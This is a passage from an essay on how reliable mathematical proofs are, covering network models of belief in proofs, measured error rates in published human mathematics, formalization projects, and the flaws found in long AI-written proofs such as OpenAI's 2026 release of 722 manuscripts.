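Physicists use the same mathematics, the Ising model, to describe magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. Below a critical temperature, most atoms suddenly line up. Viteri and DeDeo argue that belief in a proof can change just as abruptly. Influence fades with each step along any one path through the network, but the number of paths between two claims may grow exponentially with the distance between them. Once the growth in paths makes up for the fading, influence can cross the whole network. This cannot happen in a simple chain, or in a tree whose branches never rejoin.

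To see whether real proofs have the right structure, they analysed 48 Coq proofs, from Pythagoras's theorem to the four-colour theorem, and four human-written texts. Most of the Coq networks contain more than 10,000 claims. Belief rises sharply once the error rate falls below roughly 10%. At an error rate of 1%, average belief in the final theorem exceeds 99.9% for 21 of the 48 Coq proofs. The lowest figure is 93.2%, for Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

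The chain model gives very different results for the same networks. The middle column below shows the chance that every claim in the network is sound if each claim has an independent 1% chance of error.

| Text | Claims | All claims sound in the chain model | Belief in the final theorem in the network model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem (Coq) | 12,407 | practically 0% | 98.9% |
| Euclid's geometry (Greek text) | 475 | 0.8% | over 99.9% |
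| Apollonius's *Conics* | 446 | 1.1% | over 99.9% |
| Spinoza's *Ethics* | 572 | 0.3% | 90.6% |
| Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 142 | 24% | 94.1% |

(The network figures come from the 2020 version of the study. The journal *Cognition* published a revised version in 2022 as *Epistemic phase transitions in mathematical proofs*.)

Viteri and DeDeo also looked for modules, which are groups of claims with many links to one another and few to the rest of the proof. They compared how easily the simulated reader could reverse its verdict on a whole module and on the same number of claims scattered around the network. For groups of ten claims, reversing the module is typically more likely by a factor of around e¹⁰⁰. A reader can therefore come to doubt one part of a proof while still believing the rest, or become sure of one part before understanding the others.

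Trusting one direction of reasoning more does not always make the simulated reader more confident. If abduction becomes much stronger than deduction, the reader's view of the conclusion outweighs everything else, so doubts about the conclusion spread down through the proof and even excellent axioms cannot counteract them.

The barriers in Wiles's proof are about half as strong as is typical, and confidence in its theorem is lower than for Euclid or Apollonius. Viteri and DeDeo attribute this partly to dependencies that Wiles left unstated, so that his network lacks the heavily used claims that would connect distant parts of the argument. A complete network might look more like the others. But as mapped, Wiles's proof is one of the weaker cases, and it is the only modern research proof in the sample written for human readers.

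### Why many paths are not many proofs

Viteri and DeDeo present their model as an account of how people form beliefs, so their warning about persuasive but flawed arguments applies to the model too. They suggest that fatal errors might leave recognizable patterns in a network, but say that testing this would require a database of invalid proofs. DeDeo later described the model as an approximate account of mathematical experience, not a theory of mathematics itself.

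Spinoza's *Ethics* is a work of philosophy about the nature of matter and knowledge, written in the style of Euclid. At a 1% error rate, the model gives the book's conclusion 90.6% confidence, without any information about whether the arguments are good. Learning how densely Spinoza cross-referenced his conclusions would be unlikely to persuade philosophers who reject them.

Using the network model to answer premise 1 has a further problem. In the two-route calculation, either route is enough to establish the conclusion, but an arrow in a dependency network usually marks something that the proof needs. Euclid's method for halving an angle (Proposition 9 of Book I) depends on three earlier propositions. He uses one to mark off equal lengths, another to construct an equilateral triangle, and a third to show that two triangles have matching angles. The network therefore has three arrows leading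 into this proposition. The simulated reader treats them as three sources of support, so it can accept the proposition even when it rejects one of the three premises. But Euclid's proof fails if any of them is false.

More paths can even increase the risk of error. Suppose an axiom leads separately to claims A and B, a third inference leads from them to C, and each of the three inferences has a 1% chance of error. A diagram can show the same two paths from the axiom to C whether C requires both claims or only one. The argument fails about 1% of the time if either claim is enough, but about 3% of the time if C requires both.

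Viteri and DeDeo recognize that a claim may cite only the premises it depends on, and they consider reducing the weight of each citation to reflect this. They found that doing so amounts to a simple rescaling, because the number of premises per claim does not vary much. With rescaled weights, accepted premises could still outweigh a rejected one. That may be realistic for belief, since a reader who trusts most of an argument will often expect someone to repair the rest. But this belief does not show that the conclusion would still be proved if the repair failed.

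The networks also contain potential single points of failure. Claims rarely rest on many others, but a few support a very large number, sometimes hundreds of times the average. In most of the networks, the share of claims with d direct uses falls roughly in proportion to 1/d². The most heavily used claims help confidence spread in the model, but because of them, apparently separate lines of argument may share a lemma, as in the example with a 10% floor.

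An error in a hub, a lemma that many others depend on, can do far more damage than an average error. Suppose one lemma in a proof of 100 supports 60 of the others. If one lemma is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, the chance that it is the hub is only 1%, but then most of the proof is in doubt. Errors can also spread between papers that share results, as a sign error did through three manuscripts.

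In an established subject, hubs are probably safer than other claims because so many people have used them. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger has argued that nobody builds on most papers, and that the results people use repeatedly are mostly lemmas whose proofs are transparent once known. A false hub also tends to cause trouble that someone notices. Mathematicians told DeDeo that one warning sign of an error is that later results become "too easy" to obtain. These safeguards take time and many users, so they offer less protection to a lemma that first appears in a new manuscript.

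### Redundancy in long proofs by AI systems

No one appears to have measured how much redundancy long AI-written proofs contain. If they regularly give independent arguments for their main lemmas, the chain model could be far too pessimistic about them. Length alone is not evidence that they do, since a 300-page proof may contain two routes to the theorem or a single route in which every step is necessary.

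New theorems probably have less protection from errors than established mathematics. Many mathematicians produced the two hundred proofs of quadratic reciprocity over a long period, and most of the redundancy is spread across the literature. A new theorem usually has one proof. Its methods may have no track record, and readers may not yet have examples for testing its lemmas. New proofs by humans have these problems too, but the problems are worse if AI systems produce long proofs faster than mathematicians can absorb them.

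Tao's experience suggests that errors may also be harder to make conspicuous in AI-generated proofs. In The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, he says that flawed proofs by generative AI often look perfect. He describes the errors as subtle until someone spots them, when they turn out to be mistakes that no human would have made. With Borwein's negative sum, by contrast, everyone could see at once that something was wrong. Tao's remarks are one expert's impression and may not apply to newer systems, but they are a reason not to treat polished writing as evidence that a proof is robust.

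AI systems might also make redundancy much easier, because a mathematician could ask a system to prove each important lemma again by a different method, which few human authors would have the patience to do. The benefit would depend on whether errors in the new proofs were independent of errors in the old ones. If the system had misunderstood a definition, it might repeat the misunderstanding in every version. Asking several reviewers to read the same proof is another form of redundancy, but it helps to find flaws in that proof and does not provide a second proof of the theorem.

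A reader can test a manuscript's redundancy by removing one lemma at a time and checking whether the theorem still follows from the rest. Suppose a manuscript has 60 lemmas, and removing any one of 40 of them breaks the proof. If each of those 40 has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that all of them hold is 67%. Alternative proofs of the other 20 lemmas cannot raise the manuscript's chance of proving its theorem above 67%. To raise that limit, the author would have to find a way to prove the theorem without some of the 40.

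## How often accepted human proofs are wrong and how the errors are found

The examples so far used invented error rates, because hardly anyone has measured the real ones. To count errors in published mathematics, someone has to read a known set of papers closely enough to find the flaws, and few mathematicians have a reason to do that.

### Counts of errors in the literature

In 2008 the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson complained that he often found mistakes in journal articles and concluded that the literature was unreliable. In *Reliability*, a blog post about the complaint, the philosopher David Corfield (2008) added that if a single mathematician often finds mistakes, there must be a huge number of them. However, "often" doesn't give an error rate, and the mistakes could be anything from misprints to false theorems.

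Retractions and published corrections are easier to count, but they miss most errors. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on how far to trust arguments about rare disasters, cites a retraction rate of about 6 in 100,000 for the biomedical database MEDLINE. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be 0.1% to 1%, or 16 to 160 times higher, if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Mathematics may differ from medicine, but the gap shows how much these counts depend on how closely papers are checked.

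A reader who finds an error may still fail to get it corrected. In *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing*, Stoimenow (2012) describes finding an error in a monograph, working out a repair for most of it and sending the managing editor an eight-page note in 2007. A few months later, one of the two authors replied that they had never claimed the statement. Stoimenow concedes that it does not appear explicitly, but says that the proof of a main result relies on it. He asked about an erratum and received no answer. Many readers never write at all. In the discussion below Corfield's post, the mathematician John Baez says that he often sees the fix two minutes after the mistake. He then can't easily tell whether the author made a real mistake, the author wrote sloppily or he misread the passage, so he doesn't send an email.

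The most informative figures come from 84 reviews that George Bergman, a ring theorist at Berkeley and an unusually careful reader, wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport later went through them, counting a paper as containing an error if Bergman reported an incorrect statement that the author had believed and leaving out mistakes that seemed easy to correct. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, Lamport (2022) reports that 28 of the 84 papers, or a third, contained an error. Eleven of them, or 13% of the total, contained an incorrect result. These two figures are easy to confuse. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport (2019) withdraws a claim from his own talks that a third of published papers contain incorrect theorems, when he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems.

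These papers all come from Bergman's own field and are not a random sample. Even if they were, chance alone would leave the true rate anywhere between about 24% and 44%. Lamport also had to guess what each author had believed. He classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and counted 17 errors both times. He takes some comfort from this, but admits that he settled one borderline case the second time so that the totals would match. The true rate could also be higher, since Bergman may have missed some flaws. If he caught the error in 80% of the flawed papers, the rate would be 42%.

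Bergman's reviews also give evidence of how often a theorem with a flawed proof is true. The calculation from Boas's remark gave about 90%. Of the 28 papers in which Bergman found errors, 17 (61%) had no incorrect result. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Lamport left out easily corrected mistakes, which seldom make a theorem false. But 90% looks too high for serious flaws.

Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, used language models to check tens of thousands of papers from the preprint server arXiv for errors. The share of papers in which the models reported errors ranged from 3.6% in geometric topology to 13.6% in a category for history and overviews. Rivin gives no results from experts checking a sample of these reports. For four of the seven papers by Euler on his list, the verdict was that the model's own argument was wrong too. The study also gives inconsistent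 error rates for category theory, 6.1% in one place and 0% in another.

Other mathematicians collect errors without trying to estimate a rate. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) describes mistakes by prominent mathematicians and some from its author's own papers, and considers which of them software such as Maple or Sage could have caught. *Errata for ring theory literature* is a public list of errors in Bergman's field. Such collections show what kinds of errors occur, but not what fraction of papers are flawed.

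### Experiments with short proofs

Any count of wrong proofs also depends on who judges them, because mathematicians do not always agree on whether a proof is valid. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a purported proof in undergraduate calculus and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, perhaps because they could point to a particular faulty step, while those who accepted it had only failed to find one.

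Mathematicians seem to disagree much less about ordinary proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed 94 mathematicians five arguments. The mathematicians strongly agreed that the typical proofs, which used standard methods, were valid. They were divided over one argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but they knew that colleagues might judge these differently.

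*The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports interviews in which nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments. Their evaluations of the same argument changed depending on whether its supposed author was a fellow mathematician or an undergraduate. A reader may therefore excuse a gap in an expert's proof that would count against a student.

These experiments are mainly about standards. To measure the detection rate d, researchers would have to plant known flaws in research-level proofs and count how many readers find each one.

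### Two very long proofs

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement packs equal balls more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The proof had about 300 pages of text and relied on large computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but that they could not certify all of it and were too exhausted to continue. The journal published a shortened version in 2005.

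Hales was not satisfied with that outcome, so he started Flyspeck, a project to check the proof with proof assistants. According to *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the project ran from 2003 to 2014, took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines of code. In 2010, Hales and five colleagues published errata for the original proof, none of them fatal. Flyspeck followed a revised version of the argument, so it verified the theorem but not the text that the referees had read.

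The classification of finite simple groups lists the groups from which all finite groups are built, roughly as whole numbers are built from primes. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the first proof, which spans hundreds of papers and books. Nathanson gave it as an example of a theorem for which everyone else has to rely on "the judgments of the bosses in the field".

Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, declared the classification of finite simple groups complete in the early 1980s. But one case, the quasithin groups, depended on a long, unfinished and unpublished manuscript by Geoffrey Mason. Other mathematicians kept citing the classification as a theorem. The gap lasted more than two decades, until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled it in 2004 with two volumes totalling about 1,200 pages. Nie and colleagues note that Harada and Solomon later proved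 another omitted case.

In 2005 Aschbacher argued that the 10,000-page proof of the classification of finite simple groups certainly contains mistakes, because people cannot write a proof that long without making any. He thought that any single error was almost certain to be easy to correct, and that the theorem was therefore very probably true. Whether this follows depends on how many errors there are and how likely each is to be fatal. If the proof contains 1,000 errors, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being fatal, the chance that at least one is fatal is 63%. To reduce that to 1%, the chance for each error would have to be about 0.001%. The gap in the quasithin case was repairable, but fixing it was hard.

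### Voevodsky's lemma

In 2014, Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described the errors in papers of ordinary length that had led him to proof assistants. The first was in a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch, on which Voevodsky's field relied. The proof of one lemma was faulty, and the replacement, which expanded one paragraph into thirty pages, did not appear until 1993.

Voevodsky and his collaborators used a paper he wrote in 1992–93 to get around Bloch's lemma. In 1999–2000 he lectured on this work while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that a key lemma in his paper was wrong as stated. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars without noticing the error.

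Another of Voevodsky's results was false. In 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample to the main theorem of a paper that Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov had written around 1990. Simpson could not say which step of their proof was wrong, so it was unclear whether the mistake was in their proof or his counterexample. Voevodsky continued to believe the paper until 2013. He explained that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust the author and the argument resembles others known to be correct.

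### What formalization projects have found

People who formalize accepted theorems find errors in the proofs, but so far almost all have been repairable. If many of these theorems were badly wrong, formalizers should keep getting stuck, because a proof checker's kernel will not accept a proof of a false statement.

The *Annals of Mathematics* is one of the most selective journals in mathematics. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated into Lean the main theorems of 50 papers published in the journal since 2020. They list slips in nine of the papers. Human reviewers caught two, a misprint and an unstated technical condition. In the other seven papers, language models found missing assumptions without which the theorem was false. For example, a theorem about random polynomials fails in degree 2, and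 the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem requires a nonempty set.

Taken literally, 14% of these theorems are false as printed, close to the 13% of Bergman's papers that contained an incorrect result. The similarity means little, because Browning and colleagues describe almost all the slips as trivial, and Lamport tried to exclude such mistakes. The comparison mainly shows how much an error rate depends on what counts as an error.

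By 2 October 2026, outside teams had submitted Lean proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems, with the missing assumptions restored. This is good evidence that those 40 theorems are true, but not that their published proofs are correct, since the Lean proofs could use different arguments. The researchers also began with the theorems that were easiest to state in Lean.

Nie and colleagues formalized proofs as well as statements. Their project covers parts of the classification of finite simple groups, including the Odd Order Theorem, but not the quasithin case. Two books on that theorem shared a misprint in a definition, and one of them also omitted a condition from a lemma, although the condition held where the author used the lemma. A proof in a third source had an indexing error. A well-known textbook by Huppert put a divisor in the wrong one of two conditions in a theorem, and the software found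 counterexamples. The project corrected all of these errors. Nie and colleagues reconstructed part of their error list from logs and say they may have missed some.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a more serious gap in a published proof related to a problem of Erdős and Graham. The proof concerns a sequence aₙ that may sometimes fall below eⁿ. It picks an index R, takes P to be the last index before R with aₙ < eⁿ, and then uses the bound aₙ ≥ eⁿ from P + 1 to R + 1. But the choice of P guarantees the bound only for indices strictly between P and R, so R and R + 1 need a separate argument. All four target theorems were still proved.

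Many suspected errors in a paper turn out to be mistakes in its formalization. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), about a result in the theory of quantum computation, describes 25 notes that reviewers and AI agents filed when the formal version seemed to disagree with the original paper. Nine were false alarms, thirteen were resolved by repairing the formalization, and three by correcting formal theorem statements. But some of the disagreements required changes to the original paper's mathematics, such as adding an omitted condition or weakening a bound.

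The record of formalized proofs may be too favourable, because people tend to choose theorems that experts already trust and are less likely to write up a formalization that failed. It is good evidence that well-known theorems are rarely false, but weaker evidence about the average paper.

### Whether use exposes errors

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that confidence in theorems comes from a social process rather than formal checking. Mathematicians read a proof, explain it to one another, generalize it and use the result elsewhere, and a theorem that survives all this deserves trust. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis doubted that formal proofs about computer programs could earn trust in the same way, because hardly anyone would want to read them.

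Corfield's version focuses on widely used results, which are dangerous when they depend on a single weak argument. But people study the proofs of such results to see what more they can get from them, and they often find other proofs. A result on which little depends may never receive this attention, but its reliability matters less. Corfield worried that this reply might be complacent. The mathematician Efim Zelmanov compares good proofs to living organisms that evolve and go through natural selection (in Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, 2022).

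The argument assumes that people who use a theorem also examine its proof, but they often need only the statement. Researchers also tend to look through a paper for passages that help with their own work instead of reading it all. One commenter on Corfield's post worked in an area that depended on three theorems from a book more than thirty years old. He filled in every missing detail and found nothing false, but he doubted that more than ten people had ever read the material so critically.

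Suppose each careful reading has an independent 30% chance of finding a given flaw. After ten such readings, the chance that the flaw is still undetected is 3%. If a hundred papers cite the result but only two people have read the proof carefully, that chance is 49%. The number of citations is therefore a poor guide to how well people have checked a proof.

Using a theorem is also more likely to expose a false theorem than a flawed proof of a true one, because a true theorem has no counterexamples. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* gives the example of Isaac Newton, who solved a probability problem in two ways. One of his solutions was completely wrong but gave the same answer as the correct one. The essay quotes a historian who says the mistake fooled readers for more than 250 years.

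The clearest case against relying on use to expose errors is a theorem about transcendental entire functions that Noel Baker published in 1970. These functions, such as eᶻ, are smooth on the whole complex plane but are not polynomials. A region is completely invariant if the points that the function sends into it are exactly the region's own points. Baker's theorem said that a transcendental entire function has at most one such region. His proof relied on the claim that, for at least one of any two non-overlapping regions without holes, the points that the function sends into it form a set in more than one piece. About half a century later, Lasse Rempe-Gillen showed that this claim is false even for eᶻ + z.

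Specialists used Baker's theorem heavily, and several found its flawed method so useful that they adapted and generalized it, spreading the error for decades before anyone caught it. Bayer and colleagues describe how Rempe-Gillen then sorted the affected papers. He could save the main results of some by other methods, but the results of others, including some published 35 years earlier, became open questions again, as did Baker's theorem itself.

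Other errors surfaced sooner. The flawed proofs of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years. Robert Carmichael put a faulty proof in a textbook in 1914 and learned of the error when two readers questioned it. Deligne's checking exposed the error in Voevodsky's lemma about seven years after the paper appeared. The importance of these results probably helped, because it gave people a reason to read the proofs closely. That reading exposed the flaws, and none of these accounts describes a later theorem failing first. Corfield is therefore right that important results attract scrutiny, but it may take decades.

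Errors are less likely to be found in results that nobody uses. Corfield's point that the reliability of such results matters less holds only until someone needs one, and by then it may look well tested because it is old. In Bergman's first 51 reviews, eight papers contained incorrect results. Lamport found that two of the eight papers were wrong because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found errors.

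### Whether longer and newer proofs contain more errors

None of these sources reports error rates by proof length or novelty. The claim that errors increase with length usually comes from a model. For example, *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) applies the chain model to a language model assumed to get 99% of steps right.

A rate of serious flaws per page calculated from Bergman's reviews can be applied to long papers only if flaws increase in proportion to length, which is the question here. Under that assumption, if a third of papers have a serious flaw and flaws fall at random, the average paper has about 0.41 of them. If the average paper were 20 pages long (an invented figure), there would be one serious flaw for every 49 pages, and a 300-page paper would almost certainly contain at least one.

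We can't determine how often accepted proofs are wrong from famous cases either. Long proofs of major theorems attract more scrutiny than ordinary papers, so their flaws are more likely to become known. But referees may tire before they reach the end, as they did with Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture.

Formalization offers some evidence about where difficulties arise. In the Erdős–Graham project, all 16 problems that required revision fell into two groups, and half of them concerned one difficult estimate central to the argument. Nie and colleagues found that three sections of one source accounted for 77% of the changes made to reconcile parts of their formalization, but only 35% of the declarations counted. Most such changes are not corrections of published errors. But if flaws are similarly concentrated, most of the risk comes from a few difficult steps, as in the earlier example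 with routine and new steps. Page counts do not always reflect such differences. Two eight-page sections in the same project took 4,009 and 73,314 lines of Lean.

Anyone with access to Bergman's reviews could run a first test by comparing the lengths of the 28 papers that contained errors with those of the other 56, but it would detect only a large effect. Even if 18 of the 28 were in the longer half of all the papers and 10 in the shorter half, the difference would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

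## Errors in long proofs written by AI systems

Papers by human mathematicians vary in subject, in the author's care and in how much they were checked, which makes it hard to isolate any effect of length on errors. Long proofs by AI systems should be easier to study, because one model can write hundreds of them in much the same style. By late 2026 there were many such proofs, but people had read few of them closely.

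### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, the AI company OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by a model it had not released. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

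In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the most prominent families and found that some manuscripts run to 170–200 pages. No journal had reviewed any of them, and the repository's catalogue of formalizations lists their review status as "unchecked". About 42% of the main results have Lean formalizations, according to the repository description cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), and the rest have only informal proofs.

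A day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, listing repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and a change to one outdated citation. A corrected statement is more serious than a misprint because it suggests that the original theorem was false or stronger than its proof supported.

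The sign error is a small example of the damage a flaw in a hub can do. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised to see an error spread this way and suspected that people would find more. Xie lists which of the 38 families depend on other OpenAI manuscripts. Anyone estimating an error rate needs that information for the whole release, because the 722 manuscripts are not independent trials.

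Reports disagree about who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. Either way, OpenAI's checks before publication missed it.

Three of the 722 (0.4%) had been withdrawn because someone found a fatal flaw, but others may contain flaws that no one has found. Infobae still gave the number of withdrawals as three on 29 November, nearly eight weeks after the release. George Bergman found an incorrect result in 13% of the papers he reviewed. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results lack a Lean formalization, and at Bergman's rate about 28 of them would be incorrect, far more than the known errors. Either the model is more reliable than human authors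 or hardly anyone has read the proofs. Eight weeks is too short to tell which, given that Baker's false theorem stood for about half a century.

The error rate also depends on how many flawed proofs the model wrote. As an invented example, suppose it produced 350 sound proofs and 1,000 flawed ones, and OpenAI's screening caught 95% of the flawed ones. The 50 it missed would make up 12.5% of the published results. If the model had written only 200 flawed proofs, the screening would have missed ten, or 2.8% of the published results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, argues that OpenAI should also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which number in the thousands. The failed attempts would be even more useful, because they would show how often the model writes a convincing proof that doesn't work.

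Sutherland expects most of the published proofs to be correct or fixable, but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. *Slopocalypse*, a post on the mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog, reports, based on mathematicians' comments on social media, that "some of the proofs are just wrong".

### Smaller sets of results

Experts have examined some smaller sets of AI proofs more closely. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, which gave AI systems and their users a week to solve ten research problems. The mathematicians had already solved the problems, so they knew what a correct argument could look like. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* appeared soon after the results, too early for a final verdict. OpenAI tried all ten problems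 with an internal model and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Eight months later, it released 722 manuscripts on a single day.

OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviewed 18 assessments of these results and found no confirmed substantive error remaining in any main result. One alleged error arose because a reader's copy was missing a bar over a symbol, which software had dropped when extracting the text from a PDF. The audit also distinguishes partial from full confirmation of a result. For example, others had confirmed that Connes's rigidity conjecture, a statement in operator algebras, is false, but nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's stronger result about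 an infinite family.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, including one about distances between points in the plane. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after revision.

These findings are compatible if AI proofs often contain flaws but the flaws are usually repairable, which is also what formalizers have found in accepted human proofs. The samples are too small to show much more. All eleven preprints contained mistakes, but at the usual 95% confidence level, the true share of similar preprints with a mistake could be as low as 76%. If none of those mistakes was fatal, the share with a fatal flaw could still be as high as 24%. Ten August results with no known false theorem also don't show that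 the model does better than Bergman's authors, because at a rate of 13%, ten papers would have about a one-in-four chance of containing no incorrect result. OpenAI also chose which results to announce, so none of these sets is a random sample of what its models write.

### Errors that a model can recognize

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, measured errors step by step, though in formal logic rather than ordinary mathematics. They gave language models 300 problems, each with a list of premises and a conclusion that follows from them. Every step of a proof had to derive a claim from at most five earlier ones, and a program checked whether the claim followed from them. Before Arkoudas and Batzoglou imposed this limit, OpenAI's models tried to derive the conclusion in one step by citing all the premises.

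Many of the faulty steps were elementary. GPT-5.2, for example, established that A or B is true and then inferred that B is true. For each of the nine best models, Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one faulty step from every proof that contained a logical error and asked the same model whether the inference was valid. In all 928 cases the model correctly answered that it was not and gave a counterexample. The models also rated how hard each error was to recognize, from 1 (trivial) to 5 (very hard), and every model's average was below 2.

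Since the test contained only faulty steps, a model that rejected every inference would also have got them all right. The counterexamples make this explanation unlikely, because a valid inference has none. A more important limitation is that each step listed the claims it relied on. Readers of an informal proof often have to work these out before they can judge a step, so faulty steps are harder to isolate. Models also make mistakes in prose. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts confirmed errors in 26 AI proofs of classical propositions, counting repeated attempts at the same proposition separately.

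The experiment suggests that ε depends on more than what a model understands. While writing a proof, a model makes errors that it would reject if it saw them alone. Arkoudas and Batzoglou attribute this partly to the load of producing the whole proof. If that load increases as the proof gets longer, ε rises with length and the chain model overestimates the chance that a long proof is correct. For example, if the error rate at each step were proportional to the number of steps already written, doubling the length of a proof would roughly quadruple its average number of flaws.

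Arkoudas and Batzoglou also estimated how many faulty steps each model wrote in total. The table shows their estimates for three successive GPT models and three Gemini models.

| Model | Proofs with a logical error (out of 300) | Estimated faulty steps | Faulty steps per flawed proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 160 | 737 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 340 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 138 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 925 | 5.7 |
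| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 114 | 905 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 1,046 | 17.1 |

The errors are far from independent. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 3.5 faulty steps per proof. If these had fallen at random, about 291 of its 300 proofs would have contained at least one. Only 61 did, so all the faulty steps were in about a fifth of the proofs. The chain model would therefore badly underestimate the share of sound proofs.

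A step counts as faulty only if it doesn't follow from the claims it cites, so a step that uses a false lemma can still be valid. The clustering of faulty steps therefore isn't simply the result of one error invalidating everything after it. Some problems may have been so hard that the model got large parts of the proof wrong, or an early mistake may have led it into an argument that it could continue only by making more mistakes. Researchers could test the second explanation by giving a model two copies of a half-finished proof, one with a planted error, and comparing how many faulty steps it adds to each.

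### Proofs that hardly anyone can read

The size of the October release may explain why people have read so little of it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area. He found only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean verification. Another number theorist, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, found even the list of abstracts overwhelming. If the manuscripts averaged 40 pages (an invented figure), the release would contain about 29,000 pages. A mathematician who checked ten pages a day for 220 days a year would need thirteen years to finish.

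Unclear writing adds to the problem. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* calls the papers that AI companies have released "almost impenetrable to human minds". Such complaints began before October. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University on OpenAI's 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe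 the flow of fluids: "The paper is not written for humans." He uses AI in his own research and thinks the proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

Some of the difficulty comes from the mathematics. Xie notes that many of the arguments in the October release involve nested limits and large numbers of parameters, and that readers may have to trace dependencies across many sections to find the central idea. A human proof of the same theorem might also be hard to read, but its author could usually explain it in a seminar and answer questions, as Voevodsky did when Deligne checked his lectures.

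A proof that readers cannot follow is less robust because, as Larvor pointed out, readers rely on understanding an argument to correct its slips. Some flaws that an expert could have fixed therefore become fatal in practice. Readers of such a proof are also less likely to notice that a lemma is implausible, which lowers the detection rate d.

Confused writing used to be a sign that an author didn't understand the subject, and fluent use of technical language took years of training. Terence Tao has observed that flawed AI proofs often look perfect, which suggests that fluency is no longer good evidence of competence. A manuscript can be impossible to follow as a whole even when every sentence is polished. Readers therefore have to judge an AI proof's reliability by checking it for errors, which takes much longer than judging its style.

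The longest proof OpenAI has announced concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. On 26 October 2026, the company announced that a model had proved that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object. This is the first part of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The informal proof is 1,147 pages long. At the pace of the panel that refereed Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, reviewing it would take about fifteen years. OpenAI kept the proof secret while a committee of five physicists considered it. The committee wanted "to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it.

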